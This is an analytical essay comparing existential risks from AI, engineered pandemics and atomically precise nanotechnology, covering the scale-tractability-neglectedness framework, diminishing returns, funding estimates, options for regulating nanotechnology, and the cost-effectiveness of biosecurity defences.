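To rank proposals, a funder needs to know how much good the next unit of effort would do in each field. This is hard to guess directly. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks it into three ratios:

- Scale is the good done divided by the share of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the share of the problem solved divided by the proportional increase in effort.
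- Neglectedness is the proportional increase in effort divided by the extra units of effort.

When the three factors are multiplied, the share solved and the proportional increase cancel, leaving the good done per extra unit of effort. For example, suppose people already put 50 units of effort into a risk of 4 percentage points. One more unit is an increase of 2%. If tractability is 0.1, that increase removes 0.2% of the risk, or 0.008 percentage points. Multiplying the factors gives the same answer: 4 × 0.1 × 1/50 = 0.008.

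80,000 Hours turns the ratios into scores, with two extra points for every tenfold improvement, so that users can add instead of multiplying. A problem scores 16 if solving it would remove 10 percentage points of extinction risk. It scores 4 for neglectedness if the field has $1 billion a year or 10,000 staff, and 4 for tractability if doubling the effort would solve 1% of it. The total of 24 means that one extra person lowers existential risk by 0.00001 percentage points, because doubling the staff would remove 0.1 points and each of the 10,000 newcomers would contribute an equal share. 80,000 Hours warns that such figures are extremely approximate and prefers to use the scores only for comparisons.

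The formula is true by definition, but people can misuse it by changing how they define the problem halfway through. Someone might measure the scale of the danger from APM and then count all research on nanoparticle toxicity as effort against it. The field would look crowded although hardly anyone in it worked on that danger. Narrow problems also tend to score better than broad ones, because people pick out the most promising part. Comparing "a detection network for engineered viruses" with "AI safety" would therefore make work on biology look better than it should.

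Work done for other reasons can also reduce these risks, which makes it harder to judge how neglected they are. A hospital that improves its infection control isn't trying to prevent human extinction, and a company that makes its chatbot follow instructions may only want to sell it. 80,000 Hours excludes this indirect work when it assesses neglectedness, but accounts for it under tractability, because extra direct effort will achieve less if others have already tried the obvious things.

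### Why the next unit usually does less

People tend to do the easiest useful work first, so each further unit of effort usually achieves less than the one before. A common assumption is that the returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of effort does the same amount of good. Going from 5 units to 10 would then achieve as much as going from 500 to 1,000, and a single extra unit would do a hundred times more in the smaller field. In symbols:

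risk removed by the next unit = tractability × size of the risk ÷ current effort

*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) gives a reason to expect this when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Suppose people have spent z without solving the problem, and believe there is a probability p of solving it by the time total spending reaches y. If they have no idea where between z and y the solution lies, they might think each doubling of spending is equally likely to produce it. The chance that the next dollar produces a solution is then k/z, where k = p ÷ ln(y/z) and ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying this by the benefit B of a solution gives the next dollar's expected benefit, kB/z, in which B is the problem's scale, 1/z its neglectedness and k its tractability. Cotton-Barratt hadn't set out to reproduce the three-factor formula, and he takes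 the match as some evidence that the formula is sound.

He applies a version of the model to nuclear fusion. He assumes that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is an even chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times what it has been so far. The expected benefit is then $22 per dollar.

In this model, tractability varies much less than the spending a problem requires. An even chance of solving a problem with ten times the spending so far gives k of about 0.22, while an even chance with a million times the spending gives about 0.036, a sixth as much. Cotton-Barratt concludes that mistakes about difficulty usually matter less than mistakes about scale or neglectedness, unless the problem is impossible or clearly out of reach for now.

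The same pattern can appear in a field with many separate problems. Imagine ten problems that each take 1 unit of resources to solve, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100, all equally valuable to solve. If people start with the easiest, the first ten solutions take 10 units in total, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Cotton-Barratt (2015) gives new drugs as a real example in *The law of logarithmic returns*. American regulators approved them at a roughly steady rate while spending on research grew exponentially, as one would expect if every doubling of resources yielded about the same number of drugs.

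Measures against the same risk can also make one another less useful. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and a detection network would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would then remove only a quarter of a point.

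These are reasons to expect diminishing returns in work on AI, biology and nanotechnology, but weaker reasons to expect exactly logarithmic ones. Researchers can't count the existential catastrophes a field has prevented the way they can count approved drugs.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula works. They are not estimates of the actual risks or budgets.

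| Risk | Size of risk (percentage points) | Current effort (units) | Size ÷ effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | 10 | 500 | 0.02 |
| Engineered biology | 3 | 100 | 0.03 |
| Nanotechnology | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 |

If the three problems are equally tractable, the last column gives the order of priority. With a tractability of 0.1, for instance, the next unit of effort would reduce the risk from AI by 0.002 points, the risk from biology by 0.003 or the risk from nanotechnology by 0.01. Nanotechnology comes first even though its risk is a twentieth of the risk from AI, because it receives only a hundredth of the effort.

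The result depends on the assumption of equal tractability. Nanotechnology falls behind biology once its tractability is less than 30% of biology's, and behind AI once it is less than 20% of AI's. The logarithmic model suggests that tractability seldom varies by much more than a factor of ten, but a factor of about three is enough to change which risk ranks first.

Nanotechnology's lead also disappears quickly as funding grows. If the three fields are equally tractable, the first 12 or so extra units should go to nanotechnology. That brings it to about 17 units, where another unit is worth as much in biology as in nanotechnology. Further units should then go to both fields, with six for biology to every one for nanotechnology. After 70 extra units in total, nanotechnology has 25 units, biology has 150, and AI should start to receive a share. A small foundation could therefore reasonably give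 everything to nanotechnology, while a large government gave most of its money to biology and AI.

### Ord's principle of proportionality

Suppose that someone could redistribute all 605 units of effort. In the best division, the next unit would do equal good in every field, since otherwise moving a unit to a field where it did more good would reduce the total risk. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, effort must therefore be proportional to the size of each risk. AI should get about 448 units, biology 134 and nanotechnology 22.

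In *The Precipice*, Ord calls this the principle of proportionality. He applies it when risks are equally tractable or when nobody knows which is most tractable. The second case follows from the first because the good done is proportional to tractability, and someone with no reason to think one risk is more tractable than another should assign them all the same expected tractability.

Ord offers the principle as a target for the world's total spending. An individual funder should try to move that total closer to the target, which may mean spending nothing on the largest risk if others already spend too much on it. In the invented example, AI is by far the largest risk but receives 52 units more than its ideal share.

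Critics of this chapter of *The Precipice* object that Ord states the principle without proving it and merely credits it to Cotton-Barratt in an endnote. Cotton-Barratt proposes a similar rule in a companion to his essay on logarithmic returns, but only as a conjecture. He suspects that people who know the benefit of solving each problem, but not its difficulty, should work on all the problems at once, with effort in proportion to the benefits. The missing proof isn't a serious problem for Ord, because the derivation is short if returns are logarithmic, but he would have to defend that assumption.

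The same critics complain that Ord spends much of the book estimating the size of the risks but says very little about their tractability, although he admits that size alone can't settle priorities. They think equal tractability is implausible even at first sight. Scientists understand pandemics fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and policy, whereas researchers still disagree about how an AI catastrophe would unfold and how to prevent one. This is a fair criticism. If tractability differs, the ideal shares are proportional to size multiplied by tractability. If biology in the invented example were twice as tractable as the other two risks, its share would rise from 134 units to 220, and AI's would fall from 448 to 367.

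In a note on tractability, Ord suggests that changing the odds of an event by a given factor might take about the same resources whatever the event. Taken literally, this would favour the biggest risk, because halving the odds would take 4.7 percentage points off a 10% risk, 1.5 off a 3% risk and 0.25 off a 0.5% risk for the same money. But the rule doesn't depend on how much people have already spent, so it doesn't fit well with logarithmic returns, under which past spending makes further progress more expensive.

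Dividing effort perfectly may also matter less than increasing the total. In the invented example, with a tractability of 0.1, moving all 605 units to their ideal places would lower the combined risk by only about 0.05 points, while doubling the effort in every field would lower it by about 0.9 points.

### Where logarithmic returns fail

The formula fails for a field that has received no effort, because dividing by zero would make the first dollar infinitely valuable, however small the risk. It still gives enormous values when effort is close to zero, which is where errors are most likely. Cotton-Barratt warns that logarithmic returns are a poor guide to the very beginning and the very end of a field. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that in mature fields the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors, but in young fields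 it grew with the square root of the total.

A square-root rule would reverse the order in the invented example. The value of the next unit of effort would be proportional to the size of the risk divided by the square root of current effort, which gives about 0.45 for AI, 0.30 for biology and 0.22 for nanotechnology. Nobody has measured the returns to work on these risks, and the study is only indirect evidence because counting good contributors is a rough way to measure progress. Still, a funder who puts nanotechnology first because it is neglected is relying heavily on an assumption about how quickly returns diminish.

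Some projects achieve nothing until they reach a threshold. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have noticeably improved the chance of vaccinating the world against COVID-19, whereas increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. An inspection system may be useless until it covers every country that could build the banned machines. In such cases, a little more money or effort may do no good, so the funder has to judge the project as a whole.

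In the invented example, suppose that an inspection system for nanotechnology would halve that field's risk of 0.5 points, but needs 50 units, 45 more than the field has. The extra 45 units would then remove 0.25 points, compared with about 0.11 points if they went to biology with a tractability of 0.1. The system is the better choice if it has more than about a 45% chance of working. But a donor with 5 units should contribute to it only if others are likely to provide the remaining 40.

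Fixed costs have a similar effect on a smaller scale. A new institute has to hire staff and find an office before it produces any research, so its second year may be more productive than its first. Returns hardly diminish in some other work. If a laboratory can buy as many identical air filters as it needs, the hundredth may be almost as useful as the first, and a funder can learn little about the value of the next filter from how much others have already spent.

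Some problems can't be solved, however much effort goes into them. If a dangerous design were already public and anyone could build it at home, a licensing law might have a tractability close to zero. The estimate of the risk's size should already reflect any doubt about whether atomically precise manufacturing (APM) can work, since an impossible technology poses no risk. Lowering the tractability estimate for the same reason would count that doubt twice.

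A problem may also be neglected for good reasons. 80,000 Hours treats neglectedness as a good sign only when the reasons are bad, such as a lack of concern for future generations. If scientists avoid atomically precise manufacturing because they see no useful experiment to do, rather than because grey goo sounds silly, that is evidence about its tractability.

### What the three fields receive

Older estimates of spending on AI risk are badly out of date. Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2020, and Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year. The *AI safety funder bulletin* suggests that private donors alone now give much more. The total on the website of Longview, which directs money from other donors, rose from $89 million at the end of the year to $266 million in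 June. Macroscopic, another funder, plans to give $100 million this year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give between $20 million and $40 million. Some of this money may go to other causes, and a grant can appear in two funders' totals, but these sums also leave out Coefficient Giving, which the bulletin describes as by far the biggest funder in the field.

Governments and investors pay for AI safety too. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union entered the field. Venture investors have put about $268 million into safety companies. Total spending of about $1 billion a year is therefore plausible, though this figure is a guess.

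Spending on AI safety may soon rise much further. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) uses an estimate that philanthropists might be able to spend between $37 billion and $100 billion a year on all causes to try to project how much could go to AI safety. With logarithmic returns, a tenfold increase in effort on AI safety would cut the value of the next dollar spent on it to a tenth of its current level.

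The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, the most recent total Shulman and Thornley cite. They report that funding to prevent future pandemics has not increased much since then, despite COVID-19. Congress dropped $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention when the Build Back Better bill became the Inflation Reduction Act. Shulman and Thornley also consider much of the spending ill-suited to the most extreme threats.

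There seems to be no published total for spending on work on the dangers of APM. 80,000 Hours usually assumes that even an obscure problem receives at least $1 million a year, because somebody is probably working on it unnoticed.

These figures allow a very rough comparison. The first two risk estimates below are Ord's. The figure for nanotechnology is an equal share of the 2% he gave to a group of five other risks, so it is a placeholder, not his estimate.

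| Risk | Size of risk (percentage points) | Assumed spending ($ million a year) | Size ÷ spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3 | 3,000 | 0.001 |
| Nanotechnology | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

AI scores ten times higher than biology, which reverses their order in the invented example. But if only a tenth of the biosecurity money helps against the worst pandemics, biology's effective budget is $300 million and the two score the same. Adding other countries' biosecurity spending would lower biology's score again.

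Nanotechnology's figure is 40 times that of AI, but it comes from dividing a placeholder by an assumed minimum, and the assumption of logarithmic returns is least reliable in such a small field. If the two were equally tractable, nanotechnology would lose its advantage over AI once spending on it reached $40 million a year, only one twenty-fifth of the assumed budget for AI.

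## What regulating nanotechnology could achieve

Work on the dangers of atomically precise manufacturing (APM) looks like good value mainly because so few people do it. But that matters little if another million dollars would not reduce the danger. The case for the work therefore depends on its tractability, especially on whether regulators can do anything useful before the technology exists.

### What the law covers now

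Existing rules for nanotechnology are about nanomaterials. In the European Union, companies that make or import at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it under the REACH law. Since 2020 they have also had to describe any nanoscale forms of the chemical and supply safety information about them, because fine particles can behave differently in the body from larger pieces of the same material. Cosmetics makers must mark nanomaterials on the label. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency oversees nanomaterials under the Toxic Substances Control Act, and in 2017 it began requiring companies to report what they knew about the production, use and health effects of the ones they handled. Other agencies oversee nanomaterials in food, medicines and household goods.

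Most laws in 2006 covered small particles without allowing for their unusual properties. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) expected regulators to fill this gap by extending existing rules.

Under these laws, regulators assess whether a substance harms people or wildlife. The danger from APM is what the machines would make. A nanofactory could make an attack drone that sheds no particles and passes every toxicity test. Laws against nuclear and biological weapons would still apply to anyone who made them in a nanofactory, but states can legally own most of the cheap aircraft and precision munitions that Jacobstein expected. Law students who examined arms control treaties for an earlier version of his guidelines found that the treaties might not cover weapons made with the new technology.

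Jacobstein compares APM to chemical technology, which has many peaceful uses, and not to chemical weapons, so he doesn't think the weapons treaties should cover nanofactories. A treaty could still cover particular weapons.

Public money has also gone mostly to kinds of nanotechnology other than atomically precise manufacturing (APM). NYU Law Global's *Researching Nanotechnology and Selected Legal and Regulatory Issues* traces systematic regulation to an Act that the US Congress passed in 2003. The same Act led to the National Academy of Sciences' review of Drexler's calculations, but the review placed no restrictions on anyone. The federal budget for 2015 included more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology, yet Open Philanthropy found no focused effort on APM. It also heard that academics who worked on the law and ethics of nanotechnology mostly studied nanomaterials.

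### Rules against self-replication

The most detailed proposals for regulating APM come from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes the technology. Drexler had discussed safeguards in *Engines of Creation*, as Freitas and Merkle (2004) recount in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. In February 1999 the institute brought him and others to Monterey, California, to draft guidelines. The guidelines it published in 2000 prohibit artificial replicators that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

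In 2004 the Foresight Institute went further, recommending that manufacturing systems contain no self-replicating machines at all and that developers avoid such machines elsewhere except in approved and controlled circumstances. Drexler and Phoenix had argued in a paper that year that APM didn't need self-replicating machines. They said that fixed tools arranged as in a factory would be simpler and more efficient, and that a single tool taken out of the line could do nothing by itself. If they are right, developers lose very little by following the rule, which makes it much easier to get them to comply.

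The rule mainly prevents accidental grey goo, which Drexler and Phoenix already thought unlikely. It is also unclear whether the rule covers nanofactories. The guidelines define a self-replicating machine as one that contains both the equipment and the instructions to build a device like itself. A nanofactory that held the design file for another nanofactory seems to fit. If the rule covers such nanofactories, developers would have to give up much of the rapid doubling that makes APM attractive. If it doesn't, two states could have an arms race without breaking the rule.

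The 2004 guidelines are scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rate themselves from 0 to 5 on each rule. The institute proposes cheaper insurance for companies that certify compliance, an idea based on a suggestion by Bill Joy. Companies that want to use the most advanced equipment would also have to admit outside inspectors. These incentives depend on companies buying insurance and caring about their reputations, so they would do little to restrain a terrorist group or an army.

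Jacobstein cites the US National Institutes of Health's guidelines on recombinant DNA as a precedent for self-regulation. Privately funded researchers kept submitting their experiments for review even though they didn't have to. This shows that scientists will sometimes accept voluntary rules, but geneticists already had experiments to review, while nobody has a nanofactory to regulate.

### Limits built into the machines

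Other proposals would build safeguards into the hardware. In a "broadcast" design, a replicating machine stores no instructions and waits for an encrypted signal, so its operators can stop it by turning off the transmitter. If a machine does store its blueprint, designers could encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles all of it. The faulty copy would then fail, so the machines could not evolve. The 2000 guidelines add expiry dates and wiring that stops any part from working separately. Freitas and Merkle describe 137 design properties of replicators, and Jacobstein treats each one as a possible place for a control.

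A nanofactory needs limits on what it can make, and Drexler's suggestion of a restricted range of products would set them directly. The Foresight Institute's rules also call for encrypted instructions, which could stop a factory from running unapproved designs, and audit trails, which could help investigators trace a weapon to the factory that made it.

Such limits would probably work well against accidents and casual misuse. They would stop determined misuse only if every manufacturer installed them and nobody built an unlocked factory. Jacobstein accepts that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most of them. A state that owned the first nanofactories could build unlocked ones for its army. Built-in limits are therefore more useful against terrorism than against an arms race.

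Patents are another possible control, since an owner could refuse to license a design to careless manufacturers. Wen (2024), in *Differential Nanotechnology Development*, points out that proving infringement requires sophisticated, expensive microscopes, which makes enforcement practically impossible. Companies that can't enforce a patent have a reason to keep their designs secret instead, which would make the field harder to monitor.

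### Treaties and inspection

Phoenix thought that controlling APM would probably take some sort of international administration, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). He listed a black market in nanofactories among the dangers. He also thought the technology might arrive within ten years, but it did not.

Inspection would lower the risk by making it harder to build forbidden machines in secret. Jacobstein favours unpredictable visits with swift penalties for violations. Inspectors would need a legal right to enter laboratories, instruments that could recognise a forbidden machine, and governments willing to punish their own companies. Jacobstein thinks controls on nuclear weapons have partly worked, helped by the scarcity of the raw materials, but says the treaty against biological weapons was violated on a massive scale from the beginning. He hopes sensors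 made with nanotechnology will make treaties easier to verify, if the inspectors have better technology than the people they inspect.

His main argument against a ban is that even a 99.99% effective one leaves the 0.01% who ignore it, while countries that obey fall behind. But an imperfect ban could still reduce the risk. Suppose 100 groups could build nanofactories and each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. A ban that reduced the number of groups to ten would lower it to about 10%. If the ban mostly stopped careful groups, however, the remaining ten might be the most dangerous, and the gain would be much smaller. The guidelines acknowledge reasonable arguments on both sides and endorse no treaty.

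The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents and Abuse* advises people to assume that somebody will eventually escape regulation and make new weapons, and to have defences ready by then. It describes machines that would protect ecosystems and the human body, much as an immune system does. Jacobstein warns that attackers could turn such a defence against whatever it protects. A more immediate problem is that most of these defences would need the advanced nanotechnology they are meant to guard against, so hardly anyone could start building them now.

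### Watching for warning signs

Monitoring can begin before a working device exists. Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, expects a long period of visible development before the technology matures, with private companies and many academics involved, as in AI. (EA is effective altruism, and Snodin was then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities.) Even a secret government project would probably leave signs, such as a sudden stop in publications by relevant academics.

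Someone monitoring progress toward APM would follow two main routes. On the "hard" route, researchers use scanning probe microscopes to move individual atoms. On the "soft" route, they build with large biological molecules such as proteins and DNA, and hope to use the results to make stiffer and more precise machines. The first step on the soft route might be to use a protein structure to hold molecules in place while they react, which nobody had demonstrated when Snodin wrote.

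Monitoring lowers the risk only if somebody acts on the warning. If a treaty takes five years to negotiate, two years' notice is nearly useless. A monitoring programme therefore needs a list of results that would count as a warning, somebody to check for them year after year, and a plan that officials could use.

Drexler and the others Open Philanthropy interviewed also expected a warning, but its staff still listed the length of that warning as a question for further investigation. Snodin writes that the warning could fail if, for example, the hard route turns out to be much easier than it looks or AI speeds up the research. He adds that if APM does arrive soon, it will probably be because progress was surprisingly fast. A monitor would therefore have the least time in the cases where early preparation matters most.

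### The case for starting early

A field is easiest to regulate before much money depends on it. Snodin guessed that the world spent between $10 million and $100 million a year on work fairly well directed towards advanced nanotechnology, most of it at the company Zyvex and on a project at Canadian Bank Note. A regulator could talk to nearly everybody involved within a few weeks. No large industry exists to lobby against a rule, and developers could adopt safeguards now without anyone having to replace existing factories.

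Very little thinking has gone into the subject. Snodin estimated that the effective altruism movement had devoted at most half of one person's working time to it over the previous five years, and he thought much of the public work by others was poor. He argues that nobody can rule out finding something easy and valuable to do in a field this unexplored. People also have to settle on concepts before they can make forecasts or draft rules, and newcomers need time to learn the science, so a crash programme might not make up for a late start.

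Snodin also thinks that nanotechnology governance could share methods and findings with AI governance and biosecurity, in both directions. That is plausible for general questions, such as how to inspect a laboratory without exposing its trade secrets. But it is a weak reason to choose nanotechnology, because researchers could study those questions in AI or biology and apply the findings to nanotechnology later.

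### The case for waiting

A rule written for scanning probe microscopes wouldn't cover a machine developed from proteins, while a rule broad enough to cover both might also apply to scientists designing new medicines. Snodin guesses that if advanced nanotechnology existed in 2040, there would be about an 80% chance that it didn't resemble the stiff, vacuum-operated machinery of Drexler's designs. Detailed rules for that machinery could therefore easily cover the wrong technology.

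Bad rules would also do harm. Jacobstein worries that strict rules would drive research underground and delay medical and environmental benefits. At present this is mostly an argument against legislation, and it applies much less to a small group that studies the options and proposes nothing until it knows more.

Drawing attention to the technology is more dangerous, because even a small group could do it. Snodin thinks that interest in APM is so low that it would be fairly easy to increase noticeably, and that talk of military uses could push development towards weapons. Forecasting carefully when APM might arrive requires mapping the technical steps, and the same map would help anyone who wanted to build APM. He also fears that clumsy early work could make policymakers unwilling to listen later, or that researchers could wrongly decide that faster progress was desirable and do something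 irreversible to speed it up.

Drexler's books are already public and the Foresight Institute promotes nanotechnology, so silence from everyone else wouldn't keep the idea secret. A public campaign could still do more harm than good. Research shared only among a few people seems much safer, although it gives outsiders less chance to catch mistakes.

### Why the priority is low but not zero

Open Philanthropy's 2015 investigation was brief. Its staff talked to five people who knew the field and relied heavily on Drexler, with whom the write-up's author had once worked. They noted that the dispute over feasibility made policy work look premature and that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk. They were also unsure whether anyone could do anything useful then to reduce the risk directly.

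They didn't dismiss the subject, because the weapons could be very dangerous and neither governments nor philanthropists were paying it much attention. Monitoring suits this position because it costs little and leaves a funder free to support research or policy once the technology is closer to being developed.

Snodin makes a stronger case for working on it now. He puts the chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible in principle at 20% to 70%, and the chance for a version with roughly the powers Drexler describes at 5% to 25%. He is very unsure whether the technology would be good or bad overall, since it might also replace today's worst weapons with less dangerous ones. This uncertainty also affects tractability, because a grant that changes the speed of development could raise existential risk even if it achieves what the funder intended.

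He recommended that two or three people spend at least half their time on the subject within three years, perhaps growing to the equivalent of four full-time staff in five years. For a researcher equally suited to nanotechnology, biology, AI safety and AI governance, he would rank nanotechnology a bit below the others, because enough people should be available who are better suited to nanotechnology than to the alternatives.

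One commenter on Snodin's article thought that even this was premature. Snodin had taken some encouragement from the lack of a convincing refutation of Drexler's designs. The commenter replied that scientists often convince themselves that the designs won't work but gain nothing by publishing their reasons. The commenter also raised some technical doubts, such as that the best nanoscale bearings, made from nested carbon tubes, seem to have far more friction than Drexler calculated. Snodin answered that the missing refutation was still some evidence, but said that a convincing case against the designs would be valuable and that he might support work on one. He is right that it would be valuable, because a few months of paid work on friction could show that much of the worry is unnecessary and so settle very cheaply whether to regulate.

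Another commenter, who had worked at a relevant startup, guessed that a project with about $1 billion and the competence of the Apollo programme could achieve Drexler's kind of nanotechnology in under ten years. But the first company to sell such a machine would give its customers the means to build better ones and compete with it. If so, commercial investment may stay low for a long time, and a military project would be the more worrying possibility.

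### The state of the research

Progress towards atomically precise manufacturing (APM) seemed slow when Snodin wrote. Researchers at IBM first demonstrated atomic manipulation with a scanning probe microscope in 1989, and he thought the technique had not improved very much since. He guessed, very roughly, that scientists had come 10% of the way to APM in 35 years. He believed most researchers in the relevant fields had never heard of APM.

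*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes a field still at an early stage. Its applications were largely limited to specialised areas, and much of the literature was older speculation with little basis in recent results.

AI is a plausible reason for faster progress since then. Snodin had singled out David Baker's protein engineering. Baker later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two developers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. Wen mentions GNoME, an AI system from DeepMind that identified millions of possible new materials. These tools help people design parts, but building a machine that can assemble materials molecule by molecule would take much more than a list of stable ones.

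This evidence doesn't show where APM stands in late 2026. A demonstration that a protein or DNA device could build useful structures by positioning molecules would be a good reason to raise the priority. So would a large, well-funded project aimed at APM. Without evidence of either, the case for a small effort is about as strong as it was in 2022. But Snodin's expectation of a long warning depends on slow progress, and somebody should check whether it still holds after four years of rapid advances in AI.

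### A modest programme

The staff would first survey the laboratories working on both routes, recording what each has demonstrated and what it is stuck on, and would repeat the survey every year. They would agree in advance which results should trigger more spending. They could also pay a critic and a defender of Drexler's designs to examine the weakest calculations. Finally, they would carry out an exercise that Snodin proposes, in which they imagine knowing that advanced nanotechnology will arrive in ten years and work out what to do, so that officials have a plan if such a warning ever comes.

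Snodin gives staff numbers but no budget. If each full-time post costs $200,000 a year, including overheads, his initial team would cost between $200,000 and $300,000 a year. The larger programme would cost about $1 million a year, with $800,000 for four posts and perhaps $200,000 for technical reviews and a private annual workshop.

If the world now spends $1 million a year on the problem, this would double the effort. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments adopt the programme's plan, a 20% chance that they would otherwise have had nothing as good in time, and that the plan removes a fifth of the risk. Doubling the effort would then remove 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.4%, of the risk from nanotechnology. These numbers are invented, but on them even a 2% chance that publicity raises the risk by a fifth would cancel the whole benefit. Snodin suggests that funders could ask researchers to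 get approval from specific trusted people before sharing their work outside a small circle, which would add almost nothing to the budget.

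## What effort on engineered biology and rogue AI could achieve

Rules for atomically precise manufacturing (APM) have to cover machines that nobody has built. People who work on pandemics and AI can test their ideas on existing diseases and AI systems, so they have a better chance of learning whether their work helps. But both fields have many more staff than APM does, and they may already have done the easiest work.

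### Four defences against engineered pathogens

For an engineered pandemic to threaten humanity's survival, someone has to make the pathogen and release it, by accident or on purpose. It then has to spread faster than governments can respond and kill nearly everyone it reaches. Making any one of these steps less likely lowers the overall risk in the same proportion. If screening stopped a fifth of the attempts to make such a pathogen and nothing else changed, the risk would fall by a fifth.

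Many laboratories buy DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This makes the first step, obtaining the DNA needed to make a virus, harder for somebody with limited skills. Screening does little against a state that can produce its own DNA, and it may miss a design that doesn't resemble any sequence in the company's database. A determined buyer can also look for a company that doesn't screen, so even if nine companies in ten take part, much of the benefit may depend on the tenth. This is a good reason to make screening a legal duty.

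The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons. It lowers the risk mainly because a government that believes its rivals have no such weapons has less reason to build its own. Its record is mixed. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) lists the known state programmes. The United States and Canada ended theirs in 1969, before the treaty. The Soviet Union kept its programme going until 1992, and South Africa started one in 1981. Nobody knows how many other states would have started programmes without the treaty.

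The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In 2017 its support unit had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had more than 450 posts and a budget of about $77 million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggest increasing the number of people working against biological weapons by several orders of magnitude. Expanding the support unit a hundredfold would cost up to $100 million a year, far less than the United States alone spends on biosecurity. But the extra staff couldn't inspect anything unless member states let them in, and a 2016 conference to review the treaty nearly collapsed.

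Protective equipment doesn't need to match the pathogen. A respirator (a tight-fitting mask that filters the air) works about as well against a new airborne virus as against an old one. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. If respirators and cleaner indoor air cut transmission by 70%, each person would infect only 0.9 others, and the outbreak would shrink. If they cut it by 60%, each person would infect 1.2 others, and the outbreak would still grow, though more slowly. Halving a stockpile may therefore reduce its benefit by much more than half.

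Even a stockpile too small to stop an outbreak could keep essential workers alive. This matters for existential risk because survivors need food, water and electricity if they are to rebuild. If a reusable respirator with spare filters cost $50, equipping 50 million such workers would cost $2.5 billion. (The price and the number of workers are only illustrations.)

Early detection gives people time to use the other defences. If cases double every three days, an alarm raised three weeks earlier comes when there are 1/128 as many cases. Ordinary surveillance begins when a doctor orders the right test for a sick patient, so an attacker could defeat it with a pathogen that spreads for a long time before anyone falls ill. Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore favour "pathogen-blind" methods, which involve reading whatever genetic material is in a sample instead of testing for particular pathogens.

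An early alarm makes a stockpile of respirators more valuable because it gives officials time to hand them out, though the alarm is useless if nobody acts on it. Paying for both could achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. In Shulman and Thornley's example of safer research and better detection, by contrast, each measure left less risk for the other to remove.

### What stronger health systems would buy

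Millett and Snyder-Beattie also estimated what it costs to save a year of life by lowering the risk of extinction from biological weapons. Their formula is:

cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)

C is the money spent, N the number of such disasters expected in a century, L the life-years lost in each, and R the share of the risk that the money removes.

They base the cost on the World Bank's estimate that bringing all human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would take $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years, and would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. They allow $250 billion for a century of this protection. They assume that it would also reduce deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20%, but the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone who made a pathogen that deadly would probably design it to defeat medicine. Extinction would mean losing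 about 10^16 life-years if humanity would otherwise have survived for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, with 10 billion people alive at any one time.

That leaves N, the chance of extinction in a century, which they estimate in three ways.

1. They take the 2008 Oxford survey's median answers for natural and engineered pandemics.
2. They take an estimate that American research on dangerous pathogens has between a 0.002% and a 0.1% chance each year of accidentally starting a pandemic. They double it to include deliberate misuse and multiply by four to include other countries. They then assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe.
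3. They extend the pattern of past terrorism and wars, in which attacks become rarer at a steady rate as the death toll rises. If the chance that an attack kills at least x people is x^–0.5, about 14 attacks in a million would kill more than 5 billion. With one attack a year, and a 10% chance that such an attack leads to extinction, the annual risk is about 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for wars gives 0.5 in a million.

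| Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per life-year | Cost with the future discounted at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Research accidents and misuse | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Past terrorism and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

If the same spending only prevented attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people, it would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million per life-year saved. If future generations count as much as the present one, reducing the risk of extinction costs less than a hundredth as much per life-year, even on the least favourable figures.

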